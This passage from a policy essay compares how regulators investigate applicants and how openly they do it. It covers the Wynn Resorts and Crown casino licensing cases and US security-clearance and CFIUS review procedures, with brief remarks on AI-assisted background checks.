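That left Caesars' contract with the racecourse. Souter accepted that contracts can be property, but Caesars' expected profit from this one depended on the Commission granting a licence. Section 17(g) of chapter 23K gives the Commission "full discretion" over licences and gives applicants no legal right to one, so in his view Caesars had lost only the hope of a profit. Caesars relied on a case in which a Massachusetts court had protected a landowner's right to a fair decision on a dock permit. Souter replied that the landowner already had a right to improve his own shoreline, while nobody has an existing right to run a casino.

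Caesars also claimed that the state had denied it equal protection of the laws by singling it out. The Supreme Court had allowed such a claim when a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one property owner and 15 feet from the others. Souter held that such a claim needs a clear standard, so that a court can see when officials have departed from it, and that judgments about a company's integrity and reputation don't provide one.

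An applicant in Caesars' position therefore has little recourse. It has no decision to appeal, and neither constitutional claim would succeed even if it could prove that an official had rigged the investigation. It might still have a claim under state law, since the federal courts left open whether Crosby had unlawfully interfered with its contract. If the licensing statute instead entitled every applicant that met fixed criteria to a licence, a court might well find a property interest. Where the law gives officials as much discretion as it does in Massachusetts, publishing their findings is one of the few checks on an unfair investigation.

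### The settlement that investigators missed

Wynn Resorts won the licence for the Boston area in 2014, after the Bureau reported favourably on it. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Report of Suitability of Applicant Entities and Individual Qualifiers* (2013) is marked for internal circulation only, but the Commission posted it online. The journalist Bruce Mohl later quoted a passage in which the investigators wrote that they had reviewed reports raising questions about the company's founder, Steve Wynn, and found nothing to prevent them from recommending him.

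On January 26, 2018, the Wall Street Journal reported allegations of sexual misconduct by Wynn over several decades, and a $7.5 million settlement with a woman who had worked for the company. Wynn denies wrongdoing. He left the company in February 2018 and sold his shares.

At a public meeting on January 31, transcribed in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *234 Public Hearing* (2018), Wells explained why the Bureau had missed the settlement. It was a private agreement with no court filing for investigators to find. The company's lawyer had told her that, on the advice of counsel, nobody disclosed it in 2013. Wells added that casino investigators had traditionally looked at an individual's finances, criminal record and links to organised crime. Outsiders could check her account against the 2013 report, which described the investigation's methods over several pages. CBS News' *Mass. Gaming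 Commission Discusses Future Of Wynn Casino Resort* reported that within days the Commission was facing questions about the quality of its investigations.

At the same meeting, the commissioners had trouble staying away from the evidence. Commissioner Lloyd Macdonald urged the Bureau to be scrupulously fair, but he went through the newspaper's named sources and described what he had found in his own internet search. He left the Commission before it heard the case, but if he had stayed, he would have started the hearing with impressions the company had not had a chance to challenge.

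Crosby asked Wells to put as much as possible on the record. "We want the people of Massachusetts to know everything we know," he said. Wells answered that the case involved allegations of sexual harassment and assault, which called for some protection.

In September 2018 a lawyer for Steve Wynn accused Crosby of having already decided against Wynn, and a lawyer for Mohegan Sun accused him of having already decided in favour of Wynn Resorts. Crosby (2018) denied both charges in *An internal message to MGC Commissioners and Staff from Chairman Stephen Crosby*. He resigned before the case ended, because he expected opponents to use his involvement against the Commission even if he took no part in the case.

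### Steve Wynn's lawsuit

In November 2018 Wynn sued the Commission, Wells and his former company in Las Vegas to stop the release of the Bureau's findings (New England Public Media, 2018). He argued that lawyer-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with lawyers confidential, covered some documents Wynn Resorts had given the investigators. The company had chosen to cooperate, but its former chief executive still had an interest in keeping the documents secret.

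People have more reason to fight over privilege when a regulator plans to publish its findings. Wynn had more to lose in Massachusetts, where a privileged conversation might appear in a public report, than in Nevada, where the file stays closed.

While the suit was pending, the Commission's executive director, Edward Bedrosian, told the commissioners that they would receive no documents from the case. He said in December that the hearing process would already have begun without the litigation, according to New England Public Media. The suit was only one cause of delay, since the Commission had hoped to start in September and then in October, before Wynn sued. Nevada finished its own case in February 2019, finding the company suitable and fining it $20 million, according to GGRAsia (2019).

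An agreement of March 1, 2019, ended the lawsuit, as GGB News' *Massachusetts Board to Receive Wynn Investigation* reported. Two weeks later, Bedrosian said he could now release the report to the commissioners "with redactions", according to the Everett Independent. The settlement therefore kept the redacted passages from the commissioners who had to judge the company, as well as from the public. Nevada's commissioners, by contrast, may inspect their investigators' files at any time.

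### The hearing and the decision

The Commission published the report on April 2, as a three-day public hearing began. The investigators concluded that former executives had concealed allegations against Wynn (Raymond, 2019, *Massachusetts says Wynn Resorts executives concealed sexual misconduct accusations involving Steve Wynn*, Reuters). A manicurist's 2005 allegation that Wynn had raped her led to the $7.5 million settlement. The investigators found that the company had never looked into her allegation (WBUR, 2019). Wynn called the accusations "preposterous".

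The Bureau reportedly made no recommendation about the licence, although it had made one about Caesars. The commissioners therefore had to draw their own conclusion from the findings and could not be accused of simply following their staff.

Wynn Resorts (2019) had submitted an account of its reforms, which included selling its founder's stock and renaming the Everett casino. The commissioners questioned the new chief executive, Matthew Maddox, about what he had known and failed to report. They then deliberated in private for most of April (WGBH, 2019).

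On April 30 the Commission let Wynn Resorts keep its licence. It found numerous violations, mostly failures to investigate allegations properly and to notify the Commission about them, according to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *MGC Issues Decision and Order Regarding Suitability of Wynn Resorts* (2019). But it did not find substantial evidence that the company was unsuitable. It fined the company $35 million and Maddox $500,000. It also required the company to pay for an independent monitor, keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate for the 15-year term of the licence, and report any legal complaint against a qualifier immediately.

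The Commission found no evidence that the company had given false or misleading information in 2013, according to Bisnow. That finding mattered because section 13 automatically disqualifies applicants who wilfully provide such information. The section also forbids them to wilfully withhold information, but does not automatically disqualify them for it. An applicant that keeps quiet about a private settlement may therefore fare better than one that lies about it, even if both keep investigators from learning of the settlement.

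The company's fine was the largest that any American casino regulator had imposed, according to IAGR's *Record Fine Imposed on Wynn Resorts by Massachusetts Regulator* (2019). But WGBH (2019) calculated that it was less than two days' revenue for the company, which took in $6.7 billion in 2018. Both fines were paid within a month. The company had already begun hiring and taking reservations for its $2.6 billion casino, which was due to open in June, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Wynn Resorts fined $35M in Massachusetts*. Closing the project would have hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. But the Commission had an alternative to closure, since Mohegan Sun had offered to negotiate a purchase if Wynn Resorts lost its licence. It is unclear from the published reasons how far the potential harm from revocation influenced the commissioners.

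### Benefits and costs of publication

Publication let outsiders check the Commission's 54-page decision against the investigators' findings and the testimony. For example, the Commission found that Maddox had failed to require an investigation of a spa employee's complaint after someone brought it to his attention. A reader who thought he should have lost his job over this could point to the exact part of the Commission's reasoning they disagreed with.

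The commissioners disagreed about whether Maddox was suitable, which they called the most challenging question in the case. According to Bisnow, they would not reveal who had voted against him. Although the public could read the majority's reasons, it therefore could not hold individual commissioners to account for their votes.

Publicity harmed the women who made the allegations, and they had not chosen it. The manicurist had settled her dispute privately, but 14 years later reporters were repeating the details of her allegation. Removing a name from a report only partly protects someone, because former colleagues may recognise them from a job title, a date and a sum of money. The Commission's rules allow it to close a hearing to protect someone's privacy, but closing this one would have hidden the executives' answers too. Since the main question was what the company's executives knew and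 did, the Bureau could have published a full account of their conduct while saying much less about the alleged assaults.

Releasing the report on the day the hearing opened helped Wynn Resorts, because the company could answer the findings in public within days and get a ruling from the Commission within the month. In New Jersey, by contrast, for most of a year MGM's investors had only the company's summary of the findings against its partner.

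## Crown casinos in Australia: confidential checks and the public inquiries that followed

Crown Resorts runs casinos in Melbourne, Perth and Sydney. Its subsidiary Crown Melbourne holds the only casino licence in Victoria. In 2018 the state's regulator reviewed the company and found it suitable to keep the licence. By the end of 2021, public inquiries in New South Wales and Victoria had each found Crown unsuitable, largely because of conduct that began years before the 2018 review.

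### Victoria's five-yearly reviews

Victorian law requires the state's gambling regulator to investigate the casino at least every five years. The regulator must form an opinion on whether the operator is still suitable and whether the licence is still in the public interest, according to *Sixth Casino Review*, a page by the present regulator, the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC). Its predecessor, the Victorian Commission for Gambling and Liquor Regulation (VCGLR), did this job from 2012 to 2021. As in Massachusetts, the investigators worked for the body that made the decisions.

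The regulator conducted its reviews in private and let Crown comment on a draft, but it published the final report. The VCGLR's *Sixth Review of the Casino Operator and Licence* (2018) found Crown suitable and made 20 recommendations. It did not show how much evidence Crown was withholding in a separate investigation.

### The arrests in China

Crown employed staff in mainland China to recruit wealthy gamblers for its Australian casinos. In February 2015 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on foreign casinos that recruited this way. Crown's staff kept recruiting, and in October 2016 Chinese police arrested 19 of them, 16 of whom went to prison.

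The VCGLR began investigating in July 2017. The fullest account of what followed is *Crown Melbourne and the regulator*, a chapter from Victoria's 2021 Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, led by the retired federal judge Ray Finkelstein. In August 2017 Crown's chief legal officer, Joshua Preston, told the regulator that outside risk advisers had seen no substantial danger to the staff. But the advisers had warned that Chinese police monitored people who worked in the gambling business. In Preston's slide, this became people "engaged in gambling", which the VCGLR's lead investigator, Timothy Bryant, took to mean the gamblers. Crown denied any intention to mislead.

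The VCGLR first asked for documents informally, without a deadline, and began issuing formal notices in January 2018. Crown answered slowly and in pieces, and blacked out passages it considered irrelevant or privileged. Crown found many of the documents only because shareholders were suing it over the arrests and it had to search its backup tapes for their lawyers.

Bryant questioned Crown's executives between March and May 2018, with Preston and a partner from Crown's law firm, MinterEllison, in the room. Jason O'Connor, who had run the overseas business and was among those arrested, said he had known of a general campaign against corruption but not of one against casinos. His emails from the day after the announcement show that he knew about the casino campaign. He admitted this publicly to the New South Wales inquiry in 2020. He said trauma and illness had caused a lapse of memory. Finkelstein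 accepted that these might have affected him, but criticised O'Connor and the lawyers for never correcting the record.

### Legal privilege

Crown withheld the law firm WilmerHale's advice from the VCGLR under legal professional privilege, the Australian name for the lawyer-client privilege that Steve Wynn invoked in Massachusetts. The VCGLR could not see the advice until January 2020, when Crown gave up the privilege by relying on the advice in the shareholders' lawsuit. Crown had already used the advice in public in July 2019, when its board assured investors that the company had taken legal advice from reputable specialists, as Finkelstein recounts in the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence's *The Bergin Inquiry*.

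The legal advice was less reassuring than the board implied. In 2012 WilmerHale had told Crown that selling offshore gambling in China was not illegal, but that it should be cautious and avoid marketing openly. The following year, a Crown executive pointed out that the police might detain staff even if a court would not convict them. In *How a 'disgraceful' casino was rebuilt* (Planzer, 2025), Andrew Scott, deputy chair of the VGCCC, says that Crown's questions to its lawyers mattered as well as their answers. If Crown had asked how to avoid arrests altogether, one answer could have been to stop marketing. A regulator needs to be able to read the advice to know which question the company asked.

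Scott says Crown's claims of legal privilege kept "reams of vital material" from the VCGLR. But some of the most damaging documents contained no legal advice. One was a business plan that described the Chinese authorities as taking a stand against foreign casinos. Crown handed it over only after its executives mentioned such plans in their interviews. Crown argued that the plan dealt with the market outlook, not risks to staff.

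### Why the 2018 review left out the arrests

According to Scott, the VCGLR said in the Sixth Review that it could not take the arrests into account, which he attributes to the missing documents. But the regulator had reached some conclusions before it finished the review. On June 8, 2018, the VCGLR told Crown's chairman that its staff had completed a draft report on the arrests. In passages drafted for the review and dated the same day, the VCGLR said that failures of risk management and governance had contributed to the detentions.

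In response to these findings, Crown's board decided to ask the VCGLR to send the responsible minister a much shorter summary, and to consider seeking an injunction if the regulator refused. According to notes for a possible meeting, the proposal was for Preston or the MinterEllison partner to urge the VCGLR not to finalise its report, to avoid a legal challenge to its power to issue a "gratuitously damaging" one. The VCGLR published its review without findings on the arrests, so a reader could easily assume that its finding that Crown was suitable covered them. It could have published a provisional finding, or declined to call Crown suitable until it had finished its report on the arrests.

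In May 2019 the VCGLR sent Crown another draft report on the arrests. The draft found that Crown had never used its risk management system to assess the danger but was still suitable.

### What the press reported

Two months later the television programme *60 Minutes* interviewed Jenny Jiang, one of the employees who had gone to prison. She alleged that Crown had told staff to keep promoting its casinos despite the crackdown and not to cooperate with the authorities if detained. *The Age* and *The Sydney Morning Herald* reported allegations that Crown had engaged in money laundering and worked with junket operators linked to organised crime. Junket operators are agents who bring high-stakes gamblers to a casino for a commission.

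The VCGLR told Crown that it could no longer finalise its report on the arrests. It delivered the report to the minister in February 2021, more than four years after they took place. In New South Wales, where Crown was building a casino in Sydney, the Independent Liquor and Gaming Authority set up a public inquiry within weeks of the press reports. Those reports were only part of the reason, because the authority was already checking Melco, another casino company, which had agreed to buy a large stake in Crown.

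### The fine of AU$1 million

In October 2020 the VCGLR accused Crown of failing to properly vet three people connected with junkets, and later added a fourth. Police had warned Crown that one of them might have links to human trafficking and money laundering. Crown called its checks robust without mentioning that consultants had found flaws in them. On April 27, 2021, the regulator fined Crown AU$1 million, the legal maximum, and banned it from running junkets without permission.

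Scott describes this fine as the penalty for the arrests in China, but the VCGLR's *Crown issued $1 million fine for junket conduct* (2021) and Finkelstein both attribute it to Crown's junket conduct. In December 2021 Crown received a second fine of AU$1 million, for defying an order to stop dealing with an unsuitable junket operator in 2015 and 2016. The state parliament had just raised the maximum fine to AU$100 million, according to Reuters' *Crown Resorts fined A$1 million by Australia regulator for flouting junket rules* (2021).

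### How the two inquiries worked

Patricia Bergin, a retired judge, led the inquiry in New South Wales. Finkelstein's inquiry in Victoria was a royal commission, a temporary inquiry that the government appoints and gives strong legal powers. Both inquiries could summon witnesses and documents, and had lawyers question Crown's executives in public. The VCGLR could also compel answers, but it interviewed people in private and could not put them under oath.

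The inquiries differed most over legal privilege. Crown's chief executive told Bergin that MinterEllison had advised on not going ahead with a review of two bank accounts suspected of being used for money laundering. When Bergin asked for the firm's records, the firm refused to produce privileged documents, according to a transcript from the NSW Casino Inquiry (2020). Finkelstein did not face this obstacle, because under Victoria's Inquiries Act 2014 a witness cannot withhold evidence from a royal commission by claiming privilege.

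This helped Finkelstein investigate what Crown's lawyers had known. From 2011 Crown reduced its casino tax by claiming deductions that its own lawyers thought were wrong or probably wrong, and it hid the true nature of the deductions from the regulator. It repaid more than AU$61.5 million in tax and interest after the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence (2021) exposed the scheme. The VCGLR might never have seen legal advice of this kind.

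Both inquiries published their reports. Tabling Bergin's report in parliament let politicians discuss it without risking defamation suits, according to The Drop's *ILGA Report Recommends Crown Sydney No Gaming Licence*. The Victorian inquiry also put its hearing transcripts, exhibits and closing submissions online, according to Crown Resorts' *Royal Commissions*. The exhibits included a redacted copy of the VCGLR's report on the arrests, so readers could compare the regulator's work with the evidence it had missed.

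### Findings and remedies

Bergin reported in February 2021. She found that Crown had enabled money laundering through the accounts of two subsidiaries despite warnings from its bankers, had put its staff in China at risk, and had kept dealing with junket operators linked to organised crime. She concluded that Crown was unsuitable to run the Sydney casino. She recommended a forensic search for further money laundering but left the regulator to decide exactly what Crown had to change (The New Daily, 2021). The regulator gave Crown a conditional licence in June 2022, and the casino opened in August.

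Finkelstein reported in October 2021. He called Crown Melbourne's conduct "disgraceful", his shorthand for illegal, dishonest, unethical and exploitative. Besides the tax scheme, he found that Crown had helped Chinese customers get around their country's currency laws by disguising up to AU$160 million of gambling money as hotel charges. He also found that it had failed gamblers with an addiction, and had bullied and misled the regulator.

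He thought the only possible finding was that Crown was unsuitable, but he did not recommend cancelling its licence immediately. One reason was that Crown had begun costly reforms under new leaders. He also openly weighed the harm that closure would do to the state's economy and to innocent people. He proposed that a Special Manager oversee the casino for two years, with power to give its directors orders and see privileged documents. Crown would then lose its licence automatically unless the regulator was "clearly satisfied" that it had become suitable. The government accepted the plan.

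### The regulators that followed

Victoria replaced the VGCLR with the VGCCC, which regulates only gambling. New South Wales moved casino regulation to a new Independent Casino Commission in 2022. Neither state copied Nevada's permanent division between a board that investigates and a commission that decides. Finkelstein's staff had compared several foreign systems, including Nevada's, in *Best practice in gambling regulation*, a paper by the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, but his recommendations on the regulator focused on access to information and on the Special Manager.

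For the decision on Crown, however, Victoria did divide the work. The government appointed a senior lawyer, Stephen O'Bryan, as Special Manager. He and his team observed the casino from inside and reported to the VGCCC, whose five commissioners made the decision. The VGCCC also investigated for itself when Crown told a federal court that paying a AU$450 million fine at once might threaten its solvency. It found the company's finances stable.

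The VGCCC also punished Crown for past misconduct separately from deciding whether it was suitable to hold the licence. By mid-2023 it had fined Crown a total of AU$250 million, so that in 2024 it could judge the company as it was then. Scott says the possible effects of closure did not influence the decision. The state had arranged for an independent manager to take over the casino if Crown lost the licence, which made refusal a realistic option.

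No Australian court had defined "clearly satisfied". The commissioners took it to mean more than barely probable but less than beyond reasonable doubt. In March 2024 they found Crown suitable. The VGCCC (2024) published O'Bryan's final report on April 26, so the public had to wait about a month to check the decision against his findings. The regulator plans to start its next regular review in mid-2027, according to the VGCCC's *Periodic investigations into the casino operator*. Unless it brings in outsiders again, it will both investigate and decide.

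### Why the VCGLR failed

The evidence points mainly to what Crown hid from the regulator. Finkelstein found that the company and its senior executives had deliberately failed to cooperate with the regulator over the arrests. At the Bergin inquiry, Crown conceded failures that it had long denied to the VCGLR.

It is harder to show that the VCGLR's own secrecy towards the public caused the failure, because the Sixth Review was public and wrongly reassured people. Still, publicity could have helped earlier. If the VCGLR had disclosed in 2018 that Crown was resisting its notices, regulators in other states might have started asking questions. Jiang's interview also gave the VCGLR allegations it had not obtained from Crown in two years.

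Weak powers are part of the explanation. The VCGLR could not override privilege, and a fine of AU$1 million was too small to deter a company of Crown's size. But it could demand documents by notice, and disobeying a notice was punishable as contempt of the state's Supreme Court. In May 2018 the VCGLR asked Crown why it should not conclude that the company had disobeyed a notice. It sent another notice in August and a letter in November insisting that Crown comply.

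Understaffing is a weaker explanation for the regulator's failures. The Victorian government had kept the VCGLR's funding below that of its predecessors, according to Crikey's *Andrews government funding cuts nobble casino regulator* (2021). *Investigation by External Counsel into Issues Raised in the Four Corners Programme* (Freckelton and Pekevska, 2021), which examined complaints by former inspectors, found that a team of 11 covered the casino day and night and that some shifts had no inspector present. More inspectors might have noticed more suspicious cash, but they would not have found emails about China on Crown's backup tapes.

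The inspectors had also alleged that Crown effectively ran their office. Freckelton and Pekevska found no evidence of undue influence or corruption, though most of their interviewees were current or former staff of the regulator. Bergin's inquiry did not settle the matter either, because its scope excluded most dealings between politicians and businessmen, as a columnist complained in The Canberra Times' *The missing chapters of the inquiry into Crown's Sydney casino bid*.

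There is better evidence that the authorities deferred to Crown. In 2004 the state parliament made the casino responsible for vetting junket operators. Crikey reported that a former head of the regulator admitted this was his idea, because the task was too big for his agency. In 2018 the Sixth Review recommended that Crown review its controls on junkets with help from AUSTRAC, the federal anti-money-laundering agency. Crown stalled for almost a year. When the VCGLR complained, a Crown manager warned that Preston would probably call the minister. She later testified that a colleague, a former adviser to the state government, had told her to pass on this threat.

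There is no evidence that anyone made the call, and the VCGLR's complaint pushed Crown to act. The VCGLR then accepted that Crown had met the recommendation, although its own official thought Crown had not met it in substance. The official did not trust Crown to carry out a second review, so the VCGLR had outside lawyers draw up stronger controls. Finkelstein thought the VCGLR was perhaps wrong to accept Crown's claim, but he considered the outcome satisfactory.

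Bryant was still reluctant to criticise Crown's executives when he testified in 2021. He said he had lacked much of the material showing what O'Connor knew at the time of O'Connor's interview. The lawyer questioning him suggested he was being charitable. Bryant agreed that he had shown O'Connor one of the relevant emails during that interview.

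## Security clearances and foreign-investment reviews: decisions on secret evidence

Crown used legal privilege to keep evidence from its regulator, but in national security cases the government often keeps evidence from the applicant, because showing it could expose an informant or a method of surveillance. This happens in two American systems, security clearances and foreign-investment reviews. A security clearance is the government's permission for a person to see classified information. Foreign-investment reviews are done by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury Secretary, which checks whether foreign purchases of American businesses endanger national security. Both systems can seriously harm someone who never sees all the evidence. Presidents and courts have settled on a partial remedy of giving that person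 the unclassified evidence or a summary of the rest, and a chance to reply.

### Background investigation and adjudication

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most federal background investigations. An applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, arrests and drug use. Investigators compare the answers with official records, interview the applicant and people who know them, and report their findings without recommending an outcome. A different official, called an adjudicator, then decides whether to grant the clearance. For employees of military contractors, investigators and adjudicators work in separate parts of the same agency.

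Adjudicators apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the Director of National Intelligence put into effect in 2017. Its 13 guidelines cover subjects such as allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, finances, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. Unpaid debts, for example, count against an applicant, but less so if they came from an illness and the applicant is repaying them. This is much more specific than the "good character" test that Cabot criticises, and an applicant can work out in advance which facts will matter. But adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so they can deny a clearance over a suspicion too weak to support a criminal conviction.

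Clearance investigations can take months. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argues in *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) that the current process is too slow to bring outside AI experts into government during a crisis. The investigating agency now uses AI to speed up its checks. One of its officials described software that makes "little tiny decisions" and then passes them to a human (DiMolfetta, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, 2026).

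The Pentagon plans to use AI in a similar way to vet the China ties of academics it funds, after its inspector general found that it had too few staff to oversee more than 27,000 research awards. University representatives told Military Times that earlier AI-assisted assessments had drawn false conclusions about collaborations with China (*After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, 2026). David Cattler, who led the clearance agency until September 2025, said such tools should support human analysts, who can judge context and intent. People can fairly easily correct software errors they know about, but not those in files they never see.

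### Greene v. McElroy

The main U.S. decision on secret evidence in clearance cases is the Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of a company that made flight simulators and rocket launchers for the Navy. In 1951 a military board revoked his clearances. It told him that between 1943 and 1947 he had associated with communists, visited Russian embassy officials and attended a dinner held by an alleged communist front.

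At a hearing in January 1952, Greene said that the suspect friends were his former wife's and that he had visited embassies to sell the company's products. Company executives confirmed his account of the visits. The government called no witnesses. The appeal board relied on confidential reports of what informants had told investigators, and it had apparently questioned neither the informants nor the investigators. It still cleared Greene for secret work.

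In April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy overrode that decision without a hearing and told the company to keep Greene away from Navy projects. Under the company's contract, excluding an employee did not imply dismissing him, but the company had no other work for a general manager, so it let Greene go. He found a job as an architectural draftsman at about a quarter of his old salary.

Greene got a second hearing a year later. Nineteen days beforehand, the government sent him 13 charges, including membership in a bookshop association and an investment in a radio station. The charge about the dinner remained, although several Supreme Court justices had also been guests there. Board members read him statements from unnamed informants and asked him to comment. One was an old friend who said Greene had repeated his wife's political arguments. Greene could not ask this friend how well he remembered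 conversations from years earlier, or whether he held a grudge. The board ruled against Greene and refused to give him detailed findings. In 1956 he learned that the board had also doubted his honesty as a witness, though nobody had charged him with dishonesty before.

Chief Justice Warren wrote that when the government seriously injures someone on the basis of disputed facts, it must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. He thought this was especially important for testimony from witnesses, who may misremember or act from malice. But the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case on the narrower ground that neither Congress nor the President had explicitly authorised a programme under which people could lose their jobs without being able to confront and cross-examine their accusers. The Court left open whether the Constitution would permit such a programme if it were explicitly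 authorised. Justice Clark, the only dissenter, argued that nobody has a right to military secrets and that the government grants access for its own benefit.

Two years later the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a Navy commander to exclude a cafeteria cook from a weapons factory without a hearing. The Court described Greene's case as one about barring an engineer from his profession, whereas the cook had lost access to one workplace and could still work as a cook elsewhere.

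### How a contractor's employee contests a decision today

President Eisenhower supplied the missing authorisation in February 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which still governs contractors' employees. The order generally lets employees cross-examine anyone who has made a statement against them about a disputed fact, except for some confidential informants and witnesses who cannot appear because of illness or a similar reason. In those cases, the employee receives a summary of the information that is as detailed as national security permits. The government must take into account that the employee could not question the source, and only the head of the department, after personally reviewing the case, can rule against the employee. The order also allows decisions based on classified documents, provided the employee receives a summary of them. In an extreme case, the department head can dispense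 with the whole procedure.

The summary gives the employee something to answer, though a vague one may not be enough. An engineer accused of meeting a foreign agent in Vienna in May can produce a passport or a work diary, but one told only of contacts with foreign agents can do little except deny them. The rule on personal review probably protects employees more, because it gives officials a strong reason to rely on evidence they can show.

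An industrial case usually begins when the adjudicators cannot find in the employee's favour. The government sends the employee a "statement of reasons", which in clearance cases comes before the decision and lists the allegations, grouped under the SEAD 4 guidelines. The employee has 20 days to admit or deny each allegation under oath, and can ask for a hearing or for a decision on written submissions.

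An administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) hears the case. The office is part of the Defense Department's legal service, not the agency that investigated. It employs both the judge and the lawyer who argues against the clearance, in separate roles. The government's lawyer has to produce evidence for any allegation the employee denies. The employee can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's witnesses, but has to persuade the judge that granting the clearance is clearly consistent with national security. Many cases concern debts, drugs or relatives abroad, and the evidence is often a credit report or the employee's own questionnaire, so it doesn't need to be secret. The losing side can go to a three-member Appeal Board, which reviews the judge's decision for errors and takes no new evidence.

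### Published decisions without names

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) publishes its judges' decisions online, with a case number in place of the applicant's name. A typical decision lists the allegations, the judge's finding on each one and the reasons for the outcome. An applicant with a parent in China can therefore read how judges decided other cases like theirs. Researchers can also check whether judges treat similar debts differently, which they can't do with Nevada's casino files because those are closed.

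The published decisions cover only contested cases, so outsiders cannot compare them with the much larger number of clearances that adjudicators granted without a hearing. When a case involves classified facts, the judge must leave them out of the public version, and readers may not be able to follow the reasoning.

Removing names works because there are so many applicants and their problems are mostly ordinary. It would work badly for frontier AI developers, because there are only a few of them and a reader could probably identify one from its size, its investors or the date of an accident. An authority could still publish its reasoning on a general question, such as how much foreign investment it considers acceptable, once it had decided several cases.

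### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. It cited his past communist associations and his opposition to a rapid programme to build a hydrogen bomb. A three-member board under Gordon Gray, a former Secretary of the Army, heard the case in private in April and May 1954.

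Before the hearing, the board members spent a week reading FBI files with Roger Robb, the lawyer who would argue against Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see those files. The FBI was also listening to his conversations with his lawyers. The board voted two to one against restoring his clearance, although it considered him loyal. The Commission agreed, four to one, on June 29, a day before the clearance was due to expire.

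Gray had told witnesses that the Commission regarded the proceedings as confidential and would not take the initiative in releasing them. But in mid-June, before its final vote, the Commission published almost a thousand pages of testimony. One commissioner had left a summary of the evidence on a train, and the chairman, Lewis Strauss, used the danger of a leak to argue for publication. Oppenheimer's side had already given the press the charges, his reply and the board's findings, but the testimony itself had not been public. Its release harmed some witnesses. The physicist Edward Teller, who had testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands, lost many of his friends in the profession.

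Publication helped expose the unfairness of the hearing, because readers could see how Robb had used documents the defence had not been shown. The 1954 transcript left out classified passages. When the Energy Department released them in 2014, some historians thought they supported Oppenheimer. The Commission could have published its findings and reasons without the testimony, or asked each witness for permission. An authority that wants witnesses to be candid, but may later want to publish their testimony, should tell them beforehand who can lift the confidentiality and under what conditions.

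On December 16, 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision on the grounds that the process had been flawed and had violated the Commission's own regulations. She did not rule on whether Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance. He had died in 1967, so the order could only correct the record.

### Department of the Navy v. Egan

After *Greene*, which concerned what a person may see and answer, the U.S. Supreme Court considered who may review a clearance decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base in Washington state that repaired nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier convictions that he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. Everyone at the base needed a clearance, so he lost his job.

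He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal. The Court held, five to three, that the board could check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether the job required one, whether Egan could have moved to a job that did not, and whether the Navy had followed the required procedure. The board could not consider whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance.

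Justice Blackmun gave two main reasons. First, a clearance is a prediction about future behaviour, and he thought an outside body without expertise could not sensibly second-guess it. The prediction may even rest on something beyond the person's control, such as close relatives in a hostile country. Second, the standards of proof conflicted. An agency grants a clearance only if doing so is clearly consistent with national security, so it should refuse when in doubt. The review body normally requires the government to show that its case is more likely than not to be true. Under that test, the government would have to prove that a person was a risk, and doubtful cases would be decided in the person's favour.

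Justice White, who had written the opinion in *Withrow*, dissented. He objected that employees could now lose their jobs over false allegations without any hearing on whether the allegations were true. The review body could have examined classified documents in private, as courts sometimes do, and no sensitive information seemed to be at issue in this case. Egan had been able to inspect all the evidence against him. The ruling therefore protects decisions based on ordinary police records as much as those based on intelligence.

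The Court was interpreting the civil service statutes, but Blackmun also wrote broadly about the President's constitutional power over secrets. Fisher (2009) complained in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* that officials often cite the case as proof of much wider presidential powers. Later in 1988 the Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue claims that the agency had violated his constitutional rights. Whether courts can hear such claims about clearances has repeatedly caused confusion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights*.

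Because of *Egan*, contractors' employees depend heavily on the hearing inside the Defense Department. If a DOHA judge misjudges them and the Appeal Board agrees, a court is unlikely to reconsider whether they are trustworthy.

### What CFIUS keeps secret

CFIUS investigates foreign purchases and can negotiate conditions with the buyer, but only the President can prohibit a deal. Nevada similarly separates investigation from the final decision in casino licensing, though the public sees far less of the CFIUS process.

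Section 4565(c) of title 50 of the U.S. Code bars the government from making public any information or documents that companies file with CFIUS or the President for a review, and exempts this material from the Freedom of Information Act. The government may still disclose it where it is relevant to an administrative or court proceeding, give it to Congress, or release whatever the companies agree to. It may also share the material with other American authorities or allied governments for national security purposes, if they keep it confidential.

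The rule makes it safer for companies to share trade secrets and details about their investors. It binds the government but not the companies, so the public may first hear of a review from the company, as it did with MGM in New Jersey.

Section 4565(c) protects what companies tell the government but does not entitle them to learn what the government has concluded about them. Until 2014, the government usually told buyers nothing about the basis for a decision, even when the evidence was unclassified, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek*.

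### Ralls v. CFIUS

Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese nationals. In 2012 it bought four companies that were developing wind farms near a naval installation in Oregon, without first asking CFIUS. CFIUS then reviewed the purchase and ordered construction to stop. Ralls made a presentation to the committee without knowing what evidence it had to answer. On September 28, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

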